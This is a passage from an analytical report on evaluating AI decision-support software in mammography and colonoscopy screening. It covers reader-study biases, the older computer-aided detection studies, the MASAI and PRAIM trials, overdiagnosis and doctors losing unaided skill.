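where p is the prevalence and the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is in cases with a target than in cases without one. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio has to exceed only 0.02 when one case in three has a target, but 1.66 when 6 in 1,000 do. A reader who adapted fully to the test set would recall almost everyone. Researchers usually ask readers to decide as they would in the clinic, so the adaptation may be only partial. Any adaptation raises both the sensitivity and the number of false alarms in the test, without making the reader better or worse at telling the cases apart.

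Searching less reduces accuracy. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background, which roughly imitated luggage on an X-ray screen. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% of the images did. They also spent less time searching when targets were rare, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

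Some of those misses were probably slips. Someone who answers "no" hundreds of times in a row may press the key before they have finished looking. In a later experiment, other researchers let people correct their last response, and people caught many of their own mistakes. A radiologist who can reopen an exam is better protected against such slips than a volunteer in a fast computer task.

The rarity of each kind of target matters as well as the rarity of targets overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that any single sign of breast cancer can be ten times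 rarer than breast cancer itself. Players of a game have little at stake, so the 27% is a poor guide to how radiologists perform. But a test set with several examples of an unusual cancer could make radiologists look for it more than they would at work.

Not every experiment has found an effect. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues had 22 experienced radiologists look for small lesions in the same 30 chest X-rays twice. Half of the images were abnormal, but the researchers varied the number they told the readers to expect. One group, for instance, was told 9 before one reading and 15 before the other. The researchers found no evidence that these expectations affected the radiologists' interpretative skill, as Health Imaging's *Radiology* reports. If that holds generally, researchers can safely use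 enriched test sets.

However, the experiment doesn't contradict Wolfe and colleagues. Nine abnormal images out of 30 is still a prevalence of 30%, and being told that targets are rare is different from going hours without seeing one. Reed and colleagues also measured the area under the ROC curve, which could have stayed the same even if readers became more cautious.

### The same radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

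In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), David Gur and colleagues compared nine experienced radiologists' clinical decisions about whom to recall with their decisions in a laboratory experiment. The radiologists reread mammograms that they had once judged in the clinic, mixed with mammograms that none of them had read there. Both sets contained more cancers than a normal workload. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (P = 0.035), and their results varied less from person to person there (P < 0.01).

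Clinical records include a missed cancer only if it surfaces later, which could make the clinical readings look more accurate than they were. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about test sets, because if readers do worse than usual without flags, the software has more room to improve their performance and the study will overstate what it can add in a clinic.

Radiologists seem to raise more false alarms in test sets than in routine work. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read 200 mammograms with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 64%. In routine American screening, specificity is about 90%. Much of the gap comes from a difference in scoring. The test counted every "probably benign" rating as positive, whereas the large American studies did so only when the radiologist wanted immediate follow-up.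 If all those ratings counted as negative, specificity in the test would rise to 84% and sensitivity would fall to 74%. The readers would still have raised more false alarms than radiologists do at work, and they would have missed more cancers.

The same scoring problem affects the test sets that *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) collected from earlier studies. In each set, 14% to 30% of the exams showed cancer, and readers gave 43% of exams a rating that counted as a recall. Even if the readers caught every cancer, they must also have recalled roughly a fifth or more of the women without it.

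### Other differences on a working day

In routine work, radiologists can usually compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones. A spot that has not changed for six years is less worrying than a new one. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* notes that most previous studies found that earlier images improve specificity and have no effect on sensitivity. In the tomosynthesis study by Conant and colleagues, flags reduced false alarms, but readers had no earlier images. In a clinic, those images might already have prevented some of the false alarms, leaving fewer for the software to prevent.

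Readers in the sets that van Winkel and colleagues collected also had no time limit, whereas radiologists in screening programmes read long batches. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings from Norway and found that both correct and mistaken recalls became less common further into a batch. Radiologists may grow more cautious about recalling women as they work through a series of normal exams, an effect that a short test with many cancers would not reproduce.

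Where radiologists take the test seems to matter less. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of Australian test sets at workshops with 237 at the radiologists' own workplaces, and found no significant difference overall. The radiologists were not randomly assigned to a location, so the comparison is not conclusive. In both places, they also knew they were taking a test, cancers were more common than in routine work, and their decisions had no consequences for patients.

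The consequences of real decisions can lead a radiologist to recall more patients or fewer. Recalling a healthy woman causes her anxiety and further tests, while missing a cancer may delay treatment that could save a life. A radiologist may weigh these harms differently at work than in an experiment, and flags can change how they weigh them. A flag on a stored image is easy to ignore, but when the image belongs to a patient in their care, a radiologist may worry about having to explain later why they dismissed it.

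### Mammography software in American clinics

Early laboratory studies of mammography software measured how well it marked cancers on selected mammograms. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, describe how its use grew after the FDA approved it in 1998. In 2001, radiologists still used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, increased its payment for using the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. The software cost the country more than $400 million a year.

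Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of its effects in 2007. They examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states, taken from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities began using the software during those years:

| At the seven facilities | Before the software | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
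| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 exams | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The fall in specificity was far too large to be due to chance, but the rise in sensitivity could easily have been. The researchers estimated that, if the rise was real, the software led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. That cancer might have been ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which usually progresses more slowly than invasive cancer. Ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers found, perhaps because the software was good at marking the calcium specks that often accompany it.

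Fenton and colleagues also reported a lower AUC with the software (0.871) than without it (0.919). This result is less certain than the rise in recalls. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for the 19 radiologists who tested older software, the separation between women with and without cancer barely changed, from 2.15 standard deviations before the software to 2.13 after. On these figures, radiologists mainly became more willing to recall women, as in that earlier test. The lower AUC comes from a statistical model that also compared the seven facilities with 36 that never adopted the software and served older women with denser breasts. The model adjusted for those differences but could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

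The study attracted criticism, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. According to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*, Ferris Hall wrote in an accompanying editorial that it was the most comprehensive analysis of the software in breast screening to date, and he called its results surprising and disappointing. There was good reason for caution because all seven facilities used the same product, some had only just started using it, and only 156 women with cancer had been screened with it. Leaving out the first three months at each facility did not change the overall pattern, but the researchers estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure the effect on sensitivity reliably.

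Lehman and colleagues analysed 625,625 digital mammograms, taken from 2003 to 2009 and read by 271 radiologists with or without computer-aided detection software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it. Specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 exams either way. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the lack of benefit.

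Among the 107 radiologists who sometimes used the software and sometimes did not, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). The adjusted odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with the software (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). One possible reason is that radiologists relied on the absence of marks. Lehman and colleagues cite a reader study by Taplin and colleagues in which radiologists were less likely to report visible, noncalcified lesions when the program had not marked them.

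That drop in sensitivity is much weaker evidence than the overall lack of benefit. These radiologists read only 45,990 exams without the software. At the study's average cancer rate, those exams would include roughly 230 women with cancer, so a difference of 6.3 percentage points is about 15 cancers. The radiologists also used the software at some sites and not at others, so differences between the sites or their patients could have contributed to the drop. Lehman and colleagues also advise caution.

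Sensitivity has another weakness in both studies, because researchers counted a cancer only if it came to light within about a year. Suppose the software helps a radiologist find a slow-growing cancer that would otherwise have stayed hidden for two years. That cancer counts as found, but without the software it would not have counted as missed, because nobody would have known about it in time. The sensitivity figures would therefore show only part of the software's benefit. The number of cancers found per 1,000 exams does not have this problem, and it barely changed in either study.

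Neither study assigned women or radiologists to the software at random. A British trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), used random assignment to compare one radiologist using the software with two radiologists. Both found almost the same number of cancers, but the single radiologist with software recalled slightly more women. This suggests that the software could replace the second radiologist in a programme that already used two. American clinics instead gave the software to radiologists who were already reading alone, and the trial does not show that this improves their results.

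In his 2015 commentary *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton urged Congress to end Medicare's payments for the software. He argued that society should not invest broadly in new medical technology until large studies show that it works in practice.

### What the laboratory studies had missed

The early studies did not show how many marks a radiologist would have to ignore in routine screening. In the test set used in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, there were 2.8 marks per exam on average, or 11 marks in total for every exam with cancer. At the same average, 1,000 screening exams would receive about 2,800 marks. If five of the 1,000 women screened had cancer, there would be about 560 marks per cancer case, and the radiologist would find most of the five cases without CAD.

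Lehman and colleagues consider the most optimistic case, in which the software raises sensitivity by 20%. It would then help find about one more cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to act on that one mark while dismissing 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. In a test set with many cancers, a radiologist who takes a mark seriously is right far more often.

But even the laboratory evidence was mixed. Lehman and colleagues also cite a large reader study of digital mammograms in which the software had no effect on radiologists' interpretations. The failure therefore resulted partly from which early results buyers and insurers relied on, and partly from differences between the laboratory and the clinic.

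Software has since improved a great deal. Older programs relied mostly on features their designers specified, whereas current ones learn from large collections of images. Van Winkel and colleagues tested Lunit's program on six sets of mammograms and obtained AUCs from 0.847 to 0.946. Newer systems can also show far fewer marks. The older program in the comparison study marked 82% of the exams without cancer, while radiologists in MASAI saw marks only on exams scoring 8 to 10, which should be about 30% of all exams.

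Lehman's results are therefore a poor estimate of how current programs perform. But the AUCs also come from enriched sets, and cancer is still rare in routine screening, however good the software is. Better software also doesn't remove the risk that readers will assume an unmarked image is clear. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers used a recent Lunit program and still missed more of the cancers it left unmarked. Recent screening trials provide the kind of evidence for newer programs that the older ones lacked.

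### Partial remedies

The most obvious remedy is a test set with realistic prevalence. At 6 cancers per 1,000 exams, a set with 100 cancers would need about 16,700 exams. At one minute per exam, each reader would spend 278 hours, and a crossover study would double that. Dividing the exams among many readers would make the workload manageable, but each reader would then see few cancers. Readers would also still know that their decisions did not affect any patient's care.

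Reweighting is much cheaper. Researchers keep the enriched set and recalculate the results for the mix of cases in routine work. For the positive predictive value, this requires only the formula

positive predictive value = p × Se ÷ [p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)]

where Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity from the test, and p is now the prevalence in the clinic.

Results also need to be reweighted to match the mix of easy and hard cases in practice. Suppose half of the target-free cases in a test are hard, and flags raise specificity from 60% to 75% on those while leaving it at 95% on the easy ones. Overall specificity in the test rises by 7.5 percentage points. If only 5% of target-free cases in the clinic are hard, the gain there is 0.75 points. Researchers can make this correction only if they know how common each kind of case is in practice. Reweighting corrects only for the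 mix of cases, so if readers searched harder because the test contained many cancers, the recalculated figures still include the effect of that extra effort.

Inserting known targets into live work addresses that problem. Airport security has long used a version called threat image projection, in which the scanner adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag and then notifies the screener that it was a test. A hospital could similarly place old exams with proven cancers among the day's new ones. The readers would work at normal speed without knowing which cases were tests, so their behaviour should be close to normal.

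A hospital could also use inserted cases to measure how much readers depend on flags, by hiding the correct flag on a random half of them. Doing this with real patients would be unethical. Suppose each radiologist reads 10,000 exams a year and one in 200 is an inserted cancer, so 25 appear with a flag and 25 without. If the true detection rate is about 80%, the difference in detection rate between the two groups has a standard error of 11 percentage points for one radiologist. Pooling 20 radiologists reduces this to about 2.5 points, or somewhat more if they respond differently to flags. A department could therefore measure its overall reliance on flags within a year, but not each radiologist's.

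Inserting cases at that rate would raise the prevalence from 6 to about 11 per 1,000, and readers who know that their work contains hidden tests may search more carefully. That may be good for patients, but it would make the measured detection rate higher than it would be without the tests. Readers may also recognise an inserted exam by its older image quality or missing patient history. The hospital would have to intercept every inserted case before anyone called a patient, and readers would have less time for real cases.

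Frequent practice might counter the effect of rarity. According to the Association for Psychological Science, other results from Wolfe's laboratory suggest that brief retraining could help security staff adjust how they search. Radiologists could do a short practice session with many cancers and immediate feedback before reading a batch of screening exams. The benefit would have to last through hours of normal exams, and the practice could cause more false alarms if it mainly made readers more willing to recall patients.

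## Trials in routine practice and the outcomes they count

A field trial tests the system on real patients in a clinic, whereas inserted cases and reweighted results can only approximate what happens there. The result reflects the whole reading process, including the second reader and the meetings where radiologists settle doubtful cases. Researchers can also follow the patients afterwards and count some of the targets that everyone missed.

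Shadow mode, in which the software runs on live cases but nobody sees its flags, is a cautious first step. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes such a test of Google's mammography software on 9,266 cases at 12 sites. The new exams differed enough from the earlier test data that the software needed a new threshold. Shadow mode can reveal such problems without risk to patients, but it cannot show how radiologists would respond to the flags.

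### Counting the cancers that nobody found

Women who are not recalled have no further tests, so without follow-up their missed cancers count as correct normal results. Statisticians call this verification bias. If none of these women are followed up, the screening programme's measured sensitivity is 100%, because the only cancers on record are the ones it found.

The same bias can make software look worse than it is. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviews six studies that measured sensitivity or error rates. Two of them counted only cancers found at screening, so a correct flag on a cancer that the radiologists had missed would count as a false positive.

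Counting interval cancers partly solves the problem. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, often because the woman has noticed a symptom. Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, said in the Live Science article *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. Measuring deaths directly would take many more women and years.

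However, many interval cancers do not result from a radiologist's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms in 119 Swiss cases. In 82 (69%), they saw no sign of cancer even in hindsight, so they would probably have rejected a flag on any of those exams.

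Other missed cancers never become interval cancers, because a slow-growing cancer can stay hidden until the next screening. Longer follow-up catches more of these, but it also counts cancers that were too small to see at the original screening. In the study of Google's software, which followed women for 39 months, the first radiologist's sensitivity was 43.7%. In MASAI, with two years of follow-up, two radiologists without AI had a sensitivity of 73.8%. Having a second radiologist accounts for some of the difference, but the longer follow-up probably accounts for much of it.

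### How MASAI worked

The MASAI trial ran at four Swedish screening sites from April 2021 to December 2022. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening, 172 declined to take part. After each exam, a computer assigned it at random either to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's exams to read. The radiologists knew which group they were reading, but the women did not know which group they were in.

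In the AI group, radiologists could see the software's score for every exam from the start. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the marks on exams scoring 8 to 10 stayed hidden until the radiologist had finished a first look and switched them on. Only 7.2% of exams scored 10 and went to two radiologists. Radiologists had instructions to recall any woman whose exam scored in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They evidently used that exception often, since they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

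Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, checked the results after 80,000 women because removing the second reader from most exams could have led to more missed cancers. They could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had been as low as 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the main outcome after two years of follow-up.

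| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

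### Non-inferior does not mean better

The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would increase when most exams had one reader instead of two. Because no trial can prove that two rates are exactly equal, researchers decide in advance on the largest increase they would accept, called the non-inferiority margin. The MASAI team chose 20%, weighing interval cancers against the radiologists' workload. At the control group's rate, that would be about 19 extra interval cancers among 53,000 women.

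The result was

ratio = (82 ÷ 53,043) ÷ (93 ÷ 52,872) = 0.88

The standard error of the log of the ratio is roughly √(1/82 + 1/93), or 0.15, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The interval lies entirely below 1.20, so the trial showed non-inferiority, but only narrowly. By the same formula, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past 1.20.

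The trial's results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise (P = 0.41 for a difference), so they do not show that AI reduced them. Showing a reduction would require the upper limit of the confidence interval for the ratio to be below 1. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI group had 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

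Several reports nevertheless treated the reduction as proven. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* did so in its headline, and the software's maker made a similar claim in *MASAI RCT* (2026). Hall (2026) described "significant decreases" in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*. A few days earlier, in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, he had quoted Gommers and colleagues as stating that the study was "not powered to show superiority". Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers, which is true of the women in the trial but does not establish that AI caused the difference.

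The same caution applies to the most aggressive types. The AI group had 43 interval cancers of these types, 27% fewer than the control group's 59. For the ratio of the first count to the second, the formula above gives an interval of about 0.49 to 1.08, which still includes 1 (no difference).

Another weakness of non-inferiority trials is that mistakes in running them can make non-inferiority easier to show. If many women in MASAI's AI group had received standard reading by accident, the two groups' results would have become more alike. This hardly affected the trial, because software failures and repeat exams sent only 0.7% of the AI group to standard reading.

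### What the rise in sensitivity measures

The evidence that sensitivity rose is stronger (P = 0.031). The calculation treats cancers found at screening and interval cancers as the full set of cancers:

- AI group: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- Control group: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. If the AI group had found only 262 cancers and still had 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 76.2%.

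Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, a difference of 65 with a standard error of about 28. Chance may explain some of the difference, but some women in the control group probably still had undiagnosed cancers when the two years ended. If both groups actually had 420 cancers, the control group's sensitivity was about 62% rather than the reported 73.8%.

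Finding those cancers sooner may have helped the women in the AI group, because smaller cancers are easier to treat. It may also have led to overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. The next round of screening should help distinguish earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis. If AI mainly brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the control group in that round. If the total number of diagnoses in the AI group stays higher for years, overdiagnosis becomes more likely.

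Sensitivity is a poor measure of overdiagnosis, as the figures for in situ cancers show. Screening found 68 of these early cancers in the AI group and 45 in the control group. The published counts imply about 7 and 4 in situ interval cancers, so sensitivity was about 91% in both groups. In situ cancers rarely cause symptoms, so when radiologists miss one, it seldom becomes an interval cancer. Two other findings are more reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and each group had only three in situ cancers of the lowest grade, the kind least likely to progress.

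### Separating the flags from the routing

In MASAI, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read an exam, showed them a score, and marked suspicious spots. The highest scores came with an instruction to recall. The control group had none of these features, so the trial measures their combined effect.

Routing alone is unlikely to explain the extra cancers, because no exam in the AI group had more readers than an exam in the control group. At the 80,000-woman check, 208 of the AI group's 244 screen-detected cancers were in exams scoring 10, which had two readers in both groups. The improvement therefore probably came from the information the radiologists saw, but either the scores or the marks could have been responsible. One in 14 women with a score of 10 had a cancer found at screening. A radiologist who knows this may search harder and recall women more readily, even before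 switching on the marks. Lång and colleagues intended the scores to have that effect, and hoped that low scores would make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms.

In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read without seeing the software's results, and replacing one of them with the software raised detection by about 4%, compared with 29% in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the larger gain in MASAI may come from showing radiologists the AI's information as they read, or from different software. A direct test would need four groups: routing and marks, routing alone, marks alone, and neither. Until someone runs that test, a hospital that wants to keep two readers and only add marks cannot use MASAI's result to estimate the benefit.

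The results may also differ elsewhere. Radiologists at a single clinic read all the exams. Most of them were highly experienced, and as a group they recalled only about 2% of women. American radiologists in the older studies recalled around 10%, so flags may have a different effect on their false alarms.

### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

A much larger German study, PRAIM, did not use random assignment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The software, from the German company Vara, tagged 57% of exams as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist called one of these exams normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious region marked, and the radiologist could reconsider.

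Two radiologists read each exam, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with the AI. An exam belonged to the AI group if at least one of them did. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar.

Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists had been using the AI viewer to read the exams tagged normal, then switching to the ordinary viewer for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a tool for enlarging all four images together. This left the control group with a larger share of suspicious exams. That is selection bias, because the groups differed before the AI could have affected the radiologists' decisions.

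The researchers learned of the habit during the study and changed their analysis plan. They estimated each exam's chance of being in the AI group from its pair of readers and whether it had a normal tag, then gave the most weight to exams that could easily have been in either group. This adjustment works if nothing else influenced both the choice of viewer and the chance of finding cancer. The exams without a normal tag ranged from slightly doubtful to highly suspicious. The safety net would have covered 3.7% of these exams in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. That gap may come from differences between sites, which the adjustment largely handles, but it could also mean that the AI group still had more obvious cancers.

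As a check for bias, Eisemann and colleagues repeated the analysis with a placebo, which should have no effect, in place of the AI. They found a difference of 0.8%, but the confidence interval (−9.9% to 11.6%) does not rule out a bias more than half as large as the reported benefit.

PRAIM also gives more reason to worry about overdiagnosis than MASAI does. In situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women and accounted for more than half of the overall increase. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had not yet counted interval cancers, so the study cannot show whether the extra detection led to fewer of them. The paper lists Vara among its authors' affiliations.

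In one respect, PRAIM shows more about the flags than MASAI does, because its software recorded the radiologist's first judgement before showing an alert, as in a sequential reader study. Alerts appeared on 2,233 exams, and radiologists changed their judgement on 1,077 of them. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all the cancers in the AI group. The second reader might have caught some of those 204 cancers without the alert, although Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed them all. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

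The normal tags may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 exams tagged normal in the AI group, and 25 among 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The shortfall of about 16 may be a sign of automation bias. Radiologists may also have moved doubtful exams to the ordinary viewer, or the difference may be mostly chance. Even if the tags caused radiologists to miss all 16, the alerts helped them find many more cancers than that.

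MASAI did not measure the time saved by its 44% fall in readings, but the saving was probably less than 44%. The second readings it eliminated were all of lower-scoring exams, and radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on exams tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others.

### Comparing one period with the next

The simplest field study compares results before and after a clinic starts using the software. Radiology Business' *AI bolsters breast radiologists’ cancer detection rate, real world study finds* describes one by Kathy Schilling and colleagues. Nine radiologists at four sites read about 54,000 tomosynthesis exams without AI in 2018–2020 and about 49,000 with iCAD's software in 2020–2022. The cancer detection rate rose from 6.23 to 7.57 per 1,000 exams, while the recall rate stayed at almost exactly 7%.

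Chance is an unlikely explanation, since a rough confidence interval for the increase runs from 5% to 41%. But anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed, a problem known as history bias. The second period began in 2020, when the pandemic delayed many screening appointments. Women who had waited longer since their last exam would have had more time to develop a detectable cancer. The radiologists also had two more years of experience.

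Clinics that never adopt the software can help separate its effect from such changes, as they did in the 2007 study of older mammography software by Fenton and colleagues. Schilling's published comparison included no such clinics. She was on iCAD's board and consulted for the company at the time, and other authors also had roles there. Those ties matter more in this kind of study because researchers can choose which months to compare after seeing how detection changed.

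### Flags on live video

In colonoscopy, a doctor slowly withdraws a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, small growths on its lining. AI software draws a box on the live video around anything that resembles one. The doctor has a few seconds to respond before the spot leaves the screen, but can move the camera back for another look and remove the polyp immediately. A pathologist then identifies the type of polyp. Adenomas can develop into cancer, whereas most hyperplastic polyps are harmless.

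Trials usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. To count misses, researchers can examine the same patient twice in a row:

adenoma miss rate = adenomas found only in the second examination ÷ adenomas found in either examination

This gives an answer the same day, whereas interval cancers take years to appear. It still leaves out any adenoma that both examinations missed.

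*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that randomised trials have consistently found that AI raises the detection rate and lowers the miss rate. The gains were greatest for diminutive polyps (5 mm or smaller). With AI, withdrawing the camera took an average of 9 seconds longer, and doctors removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps. The review describes the extra time as unimportant but warns that removing additional harmless polyps adds cost and anxiety without preventing cancer.

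The software also draws boxes around folds, bubbles and other harmless things. The number of false activations per examination depends on how researchers count them. Suppose the camera records 25 images a second for eight minutes, or 12,000 images, and the software wrongly marks 1% of them. If each false box lasts five images, the doctor sees 24 brief flashes. If each lasts 30 images, a little over a second, the doctor sees four. Both systems have a specificity of 99% per image, but they would interrupt the doctor very differently. Trials should therefore report how many false boxes each examination has and how long they last.

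The extra 9 seconds suggest that doctors dismiss most false boxes quickly, but an average delay cannot show whether those boxes draw attention away from unmarked polyps at the edge of the picture.

Results in routine practice vary more than those in trials, particularly among experienced doctors, as Karthikeyan, Delfino and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. One reason may be that software can flag only what the camera shows, so it has less to detect when a doctor does not look behind the folds. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* compared matched patients examined with and without AI over the same period. Doctors who usually found few adenomas had almost the same detection rate with AI (20%) as without it (19.3%). Among doctors who usually found many, the rate was 45.8% with AI and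 39.2% without. Poor technique might explain why the first group's rates differed so little, but each group contained only two doctors, and even the larger difference could be due to chance.

### Whether finding more small polyps helps

Most bowel cancers begin as adenomas, so finding and removing more adenomas should prevent more cancers. But the detection rate counts a patient with one 3 mm adenoma the same as a patient with one 20 mm adenoma, and very small adenomas rarely become cancer. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* notes that most studies measure only detection and miss rates. It warns that finding more tiny polyps may lead to overdiagnosis and more follow-up colonoscopies, which have costs and risks.

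The disagreement depends largely on how many of the extra adenomas would have become cancer. Suppose AI helps doctors find an adenoma in 8 more patients out of every 100, and one in 200 of those adenomas would have become cancer. Using the AI would prevent one cancer per 2,500 colonoscopies, while 200 patients would have an extra adenoma removed and might return sooner for another examination. If only one in 2,000 would have become cancer, preventing one cancer would take 25,000 colonoscopies, and 2,000 patients would have an extra adenoma removed. A trial of detection rates would give the same result in both situations.

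It takes years of follow-up in very large groups to find out whether better detection reduces bowel cancer and deaths from it. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, an article about patients whose stool test had found blood, points to a large study called ACCEPT that could answer this question.

### Loss of unaided skill

A doctor who gets used to flags may find fewer targets without them. Budzyń and colleagues examined this in 2025 using 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI, either before or after their clinics introduced it. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. If about half of the examinations came from each period, a simple confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger, because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results.

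As in the before-and-after mammography study, something else may have changed, such as the number of patients each doctor saw in a day. Once a clinic has AI, doctors may also use it for patients they consider more likely to have polyps, which would leave patients with fewer adenomas in the unaided group. The detection rate in that group would then fall even if the doctors were as skilled as before. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also advises caution about the finding.

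Even if the fall is real, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They might be searching less carefully because they expect the software to draw a box, and could recover after a few days without it. A lost ability to recognise flat or faint polyps would probably take longer to regain, so repeated measurements after the AI is switched off could distinguish the two.

Flags might also teach doctors, especially those early in their careers, to notice polyps they used to overlook. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied both learning and deskilling in a prospective trial of doctors with different levels of experience (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The strongest design would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for several months and others to work without it, then compare their unaided results on similar patients.

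Any loss of unaided skill could also distort the trials used to evaluate AI. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they start using AI. During a trial that randomly assigns patients to an examination with or without AI, their unaided rate falls to 22% because they have come to depend on it. If their rate with AI is 28%, the trial will show a gain of six percentage points, although patients are no better off than before. Randomising the patients does not prevent this, because the same doctors examine both groups.

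MASAI had the same structure, with 16 radiologists reading for both groups. The control group's results are somewhat reassuring, because the radiologists found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, the rate Lång and colleagues had expected from the programme's earlier results. But the trial lasted only 20 months, and the radiologists kept reading without AI in about half of their sessions, which they would not do in a clinic that uses flags on every case.

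## Alert volume and alert fatigue

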